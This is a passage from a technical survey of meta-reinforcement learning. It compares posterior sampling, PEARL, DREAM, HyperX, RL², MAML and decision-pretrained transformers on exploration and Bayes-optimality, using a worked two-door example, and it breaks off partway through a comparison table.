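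In the two-door example, a policy that sees the whole belief can earn the optimal 1.6 by reading the sign first, and one that acts on the likeliest task earns 1.4 by opening the left door at once. Posterior sampling draws task A with probability 0.6 and task B with probability 0.4, then opens the matching door. The draw is correct with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so the first move earns $0.52 - 3 \times 0.48 = -0.92$ on average. The door reveals the task, all later draws are correct, and the other two moves earn 2, for a total of 1.08. (This assumes a fresh draw before every move. An agent that kept its first draw for all three moves would earn −2.76.)

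Posterior sampling comes last here, but acting on the most likely task has a worse fault. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that one slot machine always pays 1 and a 0.6 probability that it never pays, while a second machine always pays 0.6. In the most likely task, the first machine never pays, so the agent never tries it and never learns whether it pays. In 40% of tasks, the agent therefore earns 0.4 less than it could on every move. Posterior sampling tries the first machine with probability 0.4 at each move until it learns whether the machine pays, which takes 2.5 moves on average.

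### Drawing a task and keeping to it

Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) applied it to MDPs to keep agents from trusting their current best estimates and no longer exploring. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one complete MDP from its posterior and computes the optimal policy for it. It follows that policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior. The agent thus picks each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal, and explores less as the posterior narrows.

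Strens argued for keeping the same draw from the posterior for many steps, so that the agent acts on one hypothesis long enough to test it. If a goal is equally likely to be ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right, an agent that draws once reaches one of the two places in ten steps. An agent that draws again at every step wanders at random and needs 100 steps on average.

The method also takes little compute, because the agent needs only one sample from the posterior and plans in an ordinary MDP instead of the much larger BAMDP.

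### The regret guarantee

*Regret* is the return of an informed policy minus the return the agent gets. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a regret bound that holds for any prior, provided the tasks are drawn from that prior.

The proof starts from a simple fact. Let $M$ be the true task and $\hat M$ the drawn one. Given the history, both have the same distribution, namely the posterior. Write $V_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ over one episode in task $M$, and $\pi_M$ for the optimal policy in $M$. Then $V_M(\pi_M)$ and $V_{\hat M}(\pi_{\hat M})$ have the same expected value, so one can replace the other in the expected regret:

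$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_M(\pi_M) - V_M(\pi_{\hat M})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\hat M}(\pi_{\hat M}) - V_M(\pi_{\hat M})\big].$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown optimal policy. It contains only the gap between what the agent's policy would earn in the drawn task and what it earns in the real one. If the gap is large, the two tasks must differ at states the agent visits, so the episode provides data about the difference. In the two-door example, with each move as a separate episode, the policy's first move would earn 1 in the drawn task but earns −0.92 in the real one. The gap of 1.92 equals the regret.

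Adding up these gaps bounds the expected regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $K$ episodes of $T$ steps, the bound is of order $|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,T^3 K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because the bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the average expected regret per episode shrinks towards zero as $K$ increases.

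*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) improved the main term to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\,T^3 K}$, again for any prior. If the transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode, no algorithm can guarantee a better rate on the hardest priors. If they stay the same, the rate is still a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ worse than the best possible. Earlier proofs of comparable rates required the prior to treat different parts of the task as independent. This one also covers priors like the one in the two-door example, which links the sign to the doors, though the algorithm still never reads the sign.

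### Why the first few episodes can still go badly

The guarantee concerns the long run, so it is compatible with this behaviour. In the two-door example, posterior sampling loses 1.92 however long the trial lasts, and the Bayes-optimal policy loses 1.4. Over 1,000 moves they earn 998.08 and 998.6, which hardly differ, but over three moves they earn 1.08 and 1.6.

The bounds are too loose to rule out anything when there are few episodes. With 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, an agent can lose at most 10 per episode. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the 2013 bound exceeds the maximum total loss until episode 2,000. The main term of Goo and Hong's bound falls below that maximum after 200 episodes, but the bound's second term, $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|T^2$, equals the most an agent could lose in 2,000 episodes. A meta-RL agent often has fewer than ten episodes. Osband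 and colleagues note that posterior sampling is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

The loss can be much larger than in the two-door example. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with $k$ ordinary actions, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. One further action gives a reward of at most 0.5, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary action is the good one. Posterior sampling never takes this revealing action, because it is not the best action in any task, and tries the ordinary actions in turn instead. With $k = 100$, it wastes 49.5 moves on average, whereas taking the revealing action would lose less than one move's reward.

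Posterior sampling is still slow in the gridworld from the VariBAD experiments, even though that gridworld has no revealing action. The agent draws a possible goal cell, takes the shortest route to it, and draws again, often crossing cells it has already searched. Zintgraf and colleagues found that posterior sampling needed six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal, while the Bayes-optimal agent needed two.

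### PEARL

PEARL is a form of posterior sampling with neural networks, from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. It represents the task by a vector $z$. An encoder network reads each transition separately and outputs a Gaussian over $z$ with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. The belief is the product of these Gaussians, which is again a Gaussian:

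$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Each transition pulls the belief's mean towards that transition's own estimate, more strongly if the estimate's variance is small. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one $z$ from the belief, or from a standard Gaussian if it has no data yet, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The policy takes the state and $z$ as input.

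PEARL trains its encoder without labels, using the prediction error of the *critic*, a network that estimates the return of each action given the state and $z$. The encoder is also penalised for moving away from the standard Gaussian. So $z$ has to contain what the critic needs to predict returns, and the encoder can ignore the rest. Rakelly and colleagues found that this worked better than training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards or to maximise the policy's return.

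The critic and the policy learn from all stored data. Rakelly and colleagues gave the encoder only recent transitions during training, because at test time it reads transitions that the current agent has just collected. When they drew the encoder's input from all the stored data instead, performance dropped significantly.

On six families of simulated running and walking tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training samples than RL² and two gradient-based methods. Its final returns were also 50–100% higher in five of the six. Needing fewer samples is weak evidence that posterior sampling explores well, since only PEARL could reuse old data. The returns also exclude the first two episodes in each task, when exploration would have mattered most.

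A harder test had a point robot look for a goal on a semicircle, with a reward only inside a small radius around the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes, ahead of an earlier method that also used random task vectors. Here the randomness did matter. A version of PEARL with a single best estimate of $z$ in place of the Gaussian could not solve the task at all, because nothing made it try one distant place in one episode and another in the next. (Both versions had a denser reward during meta-training, since learning from the sparse one was too hard.)

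### One point per episode or a sweep of the arc

Humplik and colleagues compared their belief-network agent with PEARL on the same semicircle task, using PEARL's released code. Their agent adapted much faster because it moves along the arc in each episode, covering as much as it can, and skips the parts it has already searched in the next. PEARL goes to a single point on the arc in each episode and tries another in the next if it finds no reward.

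Suppose the arc has ten places where the goal could be, all equally likely. An agent that checks one new place per episode finds the goal in episode 5.5 on average, while one that passes five new places per episode finds it in episode 1.5 on average. Even an exact posterior would not help the first agent, because it follows a policy for a known goal, which has no reason to pass other places on the way. Humplik and colleagues' agent had task descriptions to learn from and PEARL did not, so better inference may explain part of the difference in speed, but it does not explain the sweeping.

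Many common benchmarks would not show this difference. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that if tasks differ only in how fast a cheetah has to run, trying one speed after another is already a good way to explore.

### DREAM: exploring for what an informed policy needs

Liu and colleagues consider trials in which only the return from episodes after the first counts. They train separate policies for exploring and for using what exploration finds, because when both are trained on return, learning either one depends on having learned the other. The same problem can arise in the two-door example, where every move counts. Suppose an agent early in training knows how to use what a door reveals but has not learned to follow the sign. If it opens the left door at once, it earns 1.4. If it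 reads the sign first and then opens the left door regardless of what the sign says, it earns $0 - 0.6 + 1 = 0.4$. Training therefore discourages it from reading the sign, and it cannot learn to follow the sign without reading it.

Their method, DREAM, avoids the problem by learning the second half first. Each training task has an index, and an encoder turns the index into a vector $z$ with some added noise. An informed policy takes the state and $z$ as input. The encoder and this policy together maximise

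$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{return of } \pi(a \mid s, z)\big] - \lambda\, I(z; M),$$

where $I(z; M)$ is the mutual information between the vector and the task, a measure of how much $z$ reveals about the task. The second term removes everything from $z$ that does not raise the return. In a kitchen, $z$ would keep the location of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.

The exploration policy then learns to find out $z$. A decoder network $q(z \mid h_t)$ predicts $z$ from the history, and the reward for each exploration step is the improvement in its prediction, less a small charge $c$ for the time:

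$$r^{\text{explore}}_t = \log q(z \mid h_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid h_t) - c.$$

Summed over the episode, the intermediate terms in these rewards cancel, leaving the total information gained about $z$ minus the time penalty. The exploration policy can learn from these rewards even while the informed policy still performs poorly. At test time, the agent explores for one episode, the decoder turns the history into a $z$, and the informed policy uses it.

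Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM earns as much reward in the later episodes as an agent that is given the task's identity, provided that the exploration episode is long enough, every state is reachable in each task, and training finds the optimum. They also prove that, in a simple family of problems where one action reveals the task, DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² to learn to explore, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

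The first DREAM experiment used a gridworld with four coloured buses, each leading to one of four possible goals, and some grey buses that led nowhere useful. The coloured buses' destinations differed between tasks. DREAM rode each coloured bus once to learn its destination and ignored the grey ones. Without the penalty on $I(z; M)$, it wasted its exploration on the grey buses. In another version, DREAM learned to go to a map that showed all the destinations. RL² and IMPORT got the same return as an agent that did no exploring.

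Liu and colleagues calculated the return of an ideal version of posterior sampling, with the exact posterior and the optimal policy for every task, instead of training a network. Even this version fell short, because an agent that acts as if it knows where each bus goes rides only the one it assumes will lead to its goal. It never looks at the map or tests the other buses.

The last experiment was similar to the two-door example, but the agent saw only images. A sign behind a barrier named a colour. Collecting the object of that colour earned a reward of +1, and collecting the wrong one earned −1. Only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The end-to-end agents learned to avoid all the objects and got a return of about 0.

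### HyperX: finding the plan during training

A policy that takes the whole belief as input can represent the Bayes-optimal plan, but reinforcement learning still has to find that plan. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with a simulated cheetah that had to run either forwards or backwards. It was rewarded for speed only when it was more than five units from the start, and otherwise received only a small penalty for effort. The best plan is to run far enough in one direction to find out whether it is the right one, and turn round if it isn't. VariBAD, RL², PEARL, Humplik and colleagues' method and two gradient-based methods all failed, with average returns between −1.1 and −0.1.

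Poor inference was not the reason, because the researchers trained an agent that received the exact belief, which is easy to compute with two tasks. They also tried giving the agent bonus rewards during training for reaching something unfamiliar.

| Bonus during training | Average return with the exact belief |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 |
| Unfamiliar beliefs | −3.6 |
| Unfamiliar states | 639 |
| Unfamiliar hyperstates | 824 |

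With no bonus, the agent failed even though its posterior was perfect. With a bonus for unfamiliar states, it learned to leave the middle. But when it picked the wrong direction, it only went back to the middle and stayed there, because the other side was no longer unfamiliar. A bonus for unfamiliar hyperstates also rewarded crossing to the other side after learning the task, because a familiar place combined with a new belief is an unfamiliar hyperstate.

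HyperX adds this bonus to VariBAD. One network $g$ has fixed random weights, and another network $f$ learns to reproduce its output on the hyperstates that the agent has visited. The bonus is $\|f(s, b) - g(s, b)\|^2$, which is large where $f$ has had little training. Early in training the learned beliefs carry almost no information, so HyperX adds a second bonus where VariBAD's decoder still predicts the current reward or state badly. The weights on both bonuses shrink during training, and neither bonus is used at test time. HyperX earned 820 on the cheetah task, compared with 462 for the hyperstate bonus alone and −0.7 for the error bonus alone. The same researchers also added only the hyperstate bonus to Humplik and colleagues' method, whose labels make the beliefs meaningful much earlier, and it earned 840.

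In another test, the agent could either walk round a circle until it found a hidden treasure or accept a penalty to climb a mountain from which it could see the treasure. HyperX learned to climb in all ten runs, while VariBAD, RL² and Humplik and colleagues' method always learned to walk round the circle. The bonuses are unnecessary where ordinary training already finds the good strategy, as it did on two sparse-reward benchmarks that VariBAD solved without them.

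### Which choice suits which problem

The penalty for an error matters most when the agent has only a few moves. The table below shows the two-door example with different rewards for the wrong door and everything else unchanged.

| Reward for the wrong door | Bayes-optimal | Likeliest task | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.52 |
| −3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| −30 | 0.51 | −9.4 | −11.88 |

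If the penalty for opening the wrong door is small, opening a door is the best way to find out which one is right, and all three methods do about equally well. When the penalty is large, the policy needs the whole belief. With a penalty of −30, the Bayes-optimal agent reads the sign twice and opens a door only if both readings agree. The other two open a door on the first move because they choose actions without considering how likely they are to be wrong.

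Posterior sampling is much easier to justify when the horizon is long. Its extra loss in the two-door example stays at 0.52 however many moves follow, and the Bayes-optimal plan for a large MDP may be too hard to compute. Posterior sampling suits an agent that will spend thousands of episodes in one task and can learn what it needs by trying out policies for the tasks it considers possible. The computational argument is weaker in meta-RL, because a network that takes the belief as input does its computationally heavy learning during meta-training and no planning at test time.

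A short horizon can also make it pointless to look for the best action. With a thousand slot machines and fifty moves, the agent should settle for a good machine. Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, modify posterior sampling to do this. They report that the modified version can do far better than the original when the best action is hard to identify and others are nearly as good.

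Exploring first and exploiting later is the natural choice when rewards in the first episode don't count towards the return. DREAM's exploration reward accounts for information and time but not the task's own rewards. In the two-door example, opening a door provides 0.97 bits of information about the task and reading the sign provides 0.51, so an agent that explores purely for information opens a door. If the reward from that move counts towards the return, the agent risks −3, or −30, for information it could have got from the sign while giving up less reward.

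## Policy inference: learning to go from history to policy directly

A network could learn the Bayes-optimal plan for the two-door example without computing the probability of task A, because it only has to learn what to do after each possible observation. Policy inference trains a network to choose actions directly from what it has seen, without task labels, a decoder or a separate belief.

### RL²: a memory trained only on return

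*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that can itself learn. At each step, the agent, a recurrent network, receives the new state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that shows whether an episode has just ended, and it outputs a probability for each action. The network keeps its memory between episodes of the same task, so it can use what it found earlier. The memory resets to its starting value when a new task begins.

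During meta-training, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a trial. The weights then stay fixed, so the agent can store what it learns about a new task only in its memory. The method's name refers to these two levels of learning, with a slow algorithm that changes the weights and a fast one that comes to run in the memory. The objective has no separate term for exploration, and as Hoppmann and Scholz point out, the agent explores only because learning about the task early raises its reward later.

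Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) arrived at almost the same design in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Their network resets its memory at the start of every "episode", which is their term for the whole stay in one task. When they removed the previous reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance on any of their bandits.

To see how reward alone can teach a network to use evidence, write $G_t$ for the return from step $t$ to the end of the trial. A typical training algorithm changes the weights in the direction

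$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\big(G_t - v(h_t)\big)\right],$$

where $v(h_t)$ is the return that the agent expects after that history. Actions that did better than expected become more likely after similar histories. Suppose the agent has read the sign once and seen "A", and has already learned to use what a door reveals. Opening the left door now earns 2 over the remaining moves in task A and −2 in task B. About 93.1% of the training trials that begin this way are in task A, so the average is 1.724. For the right door it is −1.724. Training therefore makes the left door more likely after "A", although the formula contains neither the task nor its probability.

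Duan and colleagues tested this on bandits where each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the average total reward for some of their settings. The Gittins index and Thompson sampling (posterior sampling with a fresh draw for each pull) both used the true prior.

| Arms | Pulls | Gittins index | Thompson sampling | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
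| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 438.9 |

RL² can do slightly better than the index strategy because the index is optimal for an endless discounted horizon, not for a fixed number of pulls. In the largest problem, however, RL² scored about 25 below the index strategy. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the index strategy's choices, it performed as well as the index strategy. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but training on reward had not produced it.

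RL² was also tested on random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, posterior sampling 138.1 and the best of the other methods 150.2. An agent takes only 100 steps in 10 episodes, and there are 50 state-action pairs, so it has to settle for a decent policy before it has learned the task well. Over 100 episodes, posterior sampling overtook RL², by 1939.5 to 1913.7, and an optimistic variant of posterior sampling earned 1973.9. Posterior sampling had time to make up for its early losses in the longer trials, which also made RL² harder to train.

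On a two-armed bandit with 100 pulls, Wang and colleagues found that their agent had less regret than Thompson sampling but more than the Gittins index. This result is for the best five of 100 training settings.

### Hypernetworks and gradient steps

In RL², the same fixed weights map the memory and the state to an action. A *hypernetwork* instead turns the memory into the weights of a second, smaller network, which maps the state to an action. The hypernetwork's output is therefore itself a policy, and two histories can lead to quite different ways of processing the same state. Beck, Xiong and colleagues train such a system only on return, as in RL².

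MAML reaches a policy by yet another way. It starts every task with the same weights $\theta$, collects some episodes, and takes one or a few gradient steps,

$$\theta_M = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_M(\theta),$$

where $J_M$ is the return in task $M$, estimated from those episodes, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Meta-training looks for a $\theta$ from which these steps work well. One can see this as a rough form of inference, in which $\theta$ acts as the prior and the episodes as the evidence. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that methods of this kind build the inference step in and limit it to a few gradient steps, whereas a recurrent network learns its own way of updating. In the two-door example, an agent that waited for a complete trial before its first gradient step would already have made all three moves.

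### Why a perfect learner behaves as if it tracked the posterior

RL² never receives a posterior, but Ortega and colleagues argue that a fully trained agent of this kind must act as if it had one. The average return over many training trials estimates $J(\pi)$, and the policy that maximises $J$ is by definition Bayes-optimal. A network that maximises the average over enough trials is therefore close to Bayes-optimal, regardless of how it computes its actions.

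The posterior enters through the way training produces its data. Suppose we collect all the training trials that begin with the same history $h_t$ and continue with the same action $a_t$. Their average return from that point on tends to

$$\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \sum_M p(M \mid h_t)\; \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t, a_t, M].$$

As in BAMCP's simulations, each task's share of these trials is its posterior probability. The network's input doesn't include which task it was in, so it can only learn an action's value averaged over the tasks, weighted by these probabilities. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule". RL² does the averaging once, during meta-training, and stores the result in its weights.

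The best action depends on the history only through the current state and the belief. A network that always takes the best action must therefore retain enough information to distinguish between beliefs whenever the difference affects its choices. This requirement concerns only behaviour, so no part of the network has to store the number 0.931.

It also has demanding conditions. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the network must be expressive enough and training must find the global optimum. Ortega and colleagues call the second assumption "very strong". In the worst case, when no two histories require the same behaviour, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial. For histories not seen in training, including longer ones, the result depends on how well the network generalises.

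Even on a small problem, an agent can get stuck in a poor local optimum. In the two-door example, it may never read the sign because it has not yet learned to follow it. RL² also got stuck this way on the HyperX cheetah task.

### What the trained memory holds

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on problems small enough to solve exactly. In ten tasks, the network had to predict the next observation, such as the flip of a coin with unknown bias or a draw from an unknown Gaussian. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits. Every task lasted 20 steps. The Bayes-optimal agents used conjugate priors for the predictions and Gittins indices for the bandits.

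The trained networks' predictions and bandit rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact agents. The bandit comparison used total reward because several policies can be optimal. Separate training runs differed early on but converged towards the same Bayes-optimal behaviour.

To find out what the networks stored in memory, Mikulik and colleagues fed the same history to a network and to the exact agent. They trained a translator, a small neural network, to turn the original network's memory at each step into the exact agent's, and did the same in the opposite direction. A translation counts as good if it is accurate and if the agent given the translated memory behaves as the other one did.

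Translating from the trained network to the exact agent worked well, so the network's memory must contain at least the information in the exact agent's memory, which for a coin is the number of heads and tails. This makes the network's memory a sufficient statistic. The reverse translation was often worse, probably because the network also retains details it doesn't need, so its memory is not the smallest sufficient statistic. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave the network in different states, and training doesn't penalise this.

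Ortega and colleagues had already plotted, in two dimensions, the memory states of a network with 20 recurrent units trained to predict coin flips. The states formed a grid much like the table of possible head and tail counts, and sequences with the same flips in a different order ended up close together.

Extracting the counts from a network's memory is weak evidence on its own, because Mikulik and colleagues could often do it about as well with untrained networks. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a good translator can recover almost anything about the history from that state. The match in behaviour shows that a trained network also uses the counts.

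These results do not show that networks reach Bayes-optimality in large problems. A two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 has only 1,771 possible final counts after 20 pulls, like Duff and Barto's coin problem. Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex cases the network may be unable to implement the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it. In such cases there is also usually no exact Bayes-optimal agent to compare the network with.

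### Where reward alone was not enough

Some problems are too hard for RL² to learn even though they are small enough to solve exactly. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the translation test on a wider set of tasks. They compared RL² with a network of the same design that learned its memory by predicting the next observation and reward, much as VariBAD does. Both came close to the optimal return on two-armed bandits, bandits whose arms changed over time, and the easier versions of the tiger problem. The memory trained on prediction was closer to the exact belief, but this did not lead to a clearly higher return on these tasks.

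RL² fell behind in the hardest tiger problem, where the tiger kept moving and listening was unreliable. It also failed on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount showed which arm gave 5. A reward of 0.3, for example, meant arm 3. RL² learned to pull the eleventh arm first but then didn't use that information consistently. The network trained on prediction learned the optimal policy.

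The difference probably arises because a network trained to predict the next reward benefits from storing the clue as soon as it has one, whichever arm it pulls, while RL² benefits only if it also pulls the right arm afterwards. The gap also appeared outside the training tasks. When Kuo and colleagues trained both networks on a moving tiger with a listening accuracy of 0.7 and tested them at 0.8, RL² scored −25.6 and the predictive network scored −15.9.

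### How much of the posterior a policy needs

With three moves left in the two-door example, the best action depends only on whether the belief is below 0.35, above 0.65 or in between. An agent could therefore remember only the label "open right", "open left" or "read the sign" instead of the exact belief and still choose correctly now, but it may need more information than the label for later choices.

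With the original rewards, the three labels are enough for the whole trial. One reading always moves a belief out of the middle range, since even a belief of 0.35 rises to 0.83 after "A" and one of 0.65 falls to 0.17 after "B". The agent then opens a door, which reveals the task.

If the penalty for opening the wrong door is 30 instead of 3, remembering the labels is no longer enough. The first reading takes the belief to either 0.931 or 0.143, and in both cases the agent should read again. If the second reading is "A", a belief of 0.931 rises to 0.992 and the agent should open the left door, but a belief of 0.143 rises only to 0.6 and the agent should open neither. An agent that remembered only "read the sign" could not tell which case it was in.

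A summary of the history thus has to support its own updating as well as the choice of action. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state this as two conditions on a summary $z_t$ that the agent updates after each step:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \hat r(z_t, a_t), \qquad p(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \hat p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The summary $z_t$ must determine the expected reward of every action, and it must predict the next summary as well as the full history does. If both conditions hold, the agent can plan with $z_t$ as its state and still act optimally. The current state and the belief together always satisfy both conditions, but some problems have a simpler summary.

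The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The three labels in the original two-door example don't meet the first condition, because the expected reward for opening the left door is $4b - 3$, which varies within the range of $b$ that each label covers. The agent can still act optimally using the labels because it never needs the exact value. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) distinguishes summaries that give the value of each action, summaries that can predict the next summary, and summaries that can predict observations. Training on return encourages only the first kind, and VariBAD's decoder encourages the third.

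The opposite mistake is to keep too little of the posterior. Suppose there are two signs, and each is either right every time, with probability 0.9, or wrong every time. After the agent has seen "A" on one of them, the probability that the left door is good is 0.931, whichever sign it was. Reading the same sign again adds nothing, because its error is fixed, but seeing "A" on the other sign raises the probability to 0.992. The agent therefore needs to know which sign it has already read, and its belief about the doors leaves this out. The full posterior includes it, because it covers eight tasks that differ in the signs as well as the doors.

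With one such sign and a penalty of −30, an agent does best by never opening a door, which gives a total of 0. An agent that treated a repeated reading as new evidence would read the sign twice, open the door the sign pointed to, and lose 2.1 on average.

A task-inference method has this gap if its labels identify only the good door. Its belief network can be exactly right about the doors without indicating which sign the policy should read next. Humplik and colleagues' agent can fill the gap because its policy has its own memory.

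### The decision-pretrained transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also train a model to map history directly to actions, but they train it on optimal actions instead of reward. Each training example for their *decision-pretrained transformer* (DPT) consists of a set of transitions $D$ from one task, a state $s$, and the action that an optimal informed policy would take in $s$. The transformer learns to predict this action under the log loss. In a new task, it starts with no transitions, samples an action from its output, adds the result to $D$, and repeats, all without changing its weights. Researchers call this *in-context* reinforcement learning.

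DPT uses privileged information, since choosing the correct action requires knowing the task, so it isn't policy inference in the strict sense. As with a belief network, the log loss has its minimum at the true conditional probabilities:

$$q(a \mid s, D) = \sum_M p(M \mid D)\, \pi_M(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_M$ is the optimal policy for task $M$. This is the posterior probability that $a$ is the right action. Sampling from it is equivalent to drawing a task from the posterior and taking that task's best action, which is posterior sampling.

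Ortega and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the training signal determines which strategy a network learns. A network trained to imitate expert actions learns posterior sampling, while one trained to maximize reward learns the Bayes-optimal policy. In the two-door example, a perfectly trained DPT therefore never reads the sign and earns 1.08 instead of 1.6, and more data or a larger network would not change this.

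DPT does well where trying things out is a good way to explore. Lee and colleagues found that it matched Thompson sampling and another standard exploration method on five-armed bandits, although they had trained it only on randomly collected data. They also trained it on bandits whose rewards depended on a few hidden features, using data from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored these features. DPT learned to use the features and did almost as well as an algorithm that was given them.

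In the Dark Room test, an agent must find a hidden goal in a ten-by-ten grid and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. Given random data with an average return of 1.1, DPT produced a policy with a return of 61.5 on goals it had not seen in training. When DPT collected its own data, it reached a higher final return than RL², but it had 40 episodes to adapt, whereas Lee and colleagues trained and tested RL² with four.

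The proof that DPT performs posterior sampling assumes that the transformer fits the training distribution exactly and that whoever collected the transitions did not know the task. For problems with more than one step per episode, the proof also requires a change to the training. DPT samples every action separately, so it can switch from one hypothesis to another between steps, which Strens wanted to avoid. In the modified version, the transformer also receives the actions it has already taken in the episode and treats them as correct, so its later actions fit the earlier ones. The experiments used the unmodified version, which only approximates posterior sampling.

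### Larger transformers and a direct test

By 2026 researchers had extended DPT in several directions. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces the rewards in the context with preferences, and *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) has the transformer output an estimated value for each action. In the largest experiment, *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten areas, including robot hands, driving and heating buildings. These tasks have continuous actions, often with several good choices that are far apart, so the team replaced the usual output with one that can represent and sample from distributions with several separate peaks.

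On the training tasks, the agent started without any data and improved over successive episodes in most areas, ending near the level of the expert policies it had learned from. Polubarov and colleagues also tested it on 46 new tasks, with up to 2,500 steps of expert demonstration as context. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, it scored between 78 and 102 in four of the ten areas. The agent didn't have to explore because it was given demonstrations, so this result shows only how well it can infer a policy from good examples.

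In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained DPTs really sample from a posterior, using three kinds of bandit. A posterior sampler's choices should depend only on how often it has pulled each arm and the arm's total reward (or on a similar summary when the arms share features). The researchers therefore sorted the history by reward, or replaced the individual rewards while leaving each arm's total unchanged. DPT's action probabilities shifted systematically in every test. Removing the transformer's sensitivity to order eliminated the effect of sorting by construction, but replacing the rewards still shifted the probabilities.

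Another test used the fact that a Bayesian agent's belief stays the same on average as new data arrive. A posterior sampler's probability of choosing an arm should therefore stay the same on average when it generates future data and updates on them. DPT cannot generate data because it predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. One failed every test and the other passed only two.

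Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect even a small systematic difference, so these failures do not mean that the networks act badly. On one kind of bandit, one variant's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. A network can evidently get about the same returns as a posterior sampler without being one, so good returns alone cannot show that it has learned to infer the task.

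## Which route works better: the controlled comparisons

In the early comparisons, Humplik et al., Zintgraf et al., Kamienny et al., and Liu et al. all found that their task-inference agents outperformed a plain recurrent agent trained on return. But each group was introducing a new method and used the recurrent agent as a baseline, and researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the baselines.

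By contrast, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) found in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that simple recurrent agents were competitive with specialised methods. Beck and colleagues considered this evidence inconclusive for meta-RL. By their account, the 2022 study included only one method designed for meta-RL, VariBAD, and took VariBAD's results or settings from the original papers. The study tuned the recurrent agents separately for each benchmark, including their architecture, inputs, learning algorithm and how much history they received. Even with this advantage, the recurrent agent beat VariBAD on only one of four MuJoCo domains, tied on another and clearly lost on the other two.

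### The recurrent hypernetwork study

Beck and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of their own, in which every method had the same number of environment steps and nearly the same tuning. The main agents were these:

| Agent | What trains the summary of the history | How the policy uses the summary |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (the same as RL²) | Return | As its only input |
| RNN+HN | Return | A hypernetwork turns it into the policy's weights |
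| TI Naive | Predicting a given task label | As an input beside the state |
| TI | Predicting a task description learned by an informed policy | As an input beside the state |
| TI++HN | The same as TI, with extra data from the informed policy's training | Through a hypernetwork that starts from the informed policy's |
| VI+HN | Predicting the states and rewards of the whole trial, as in VariBAD | Through a hypernetwork |

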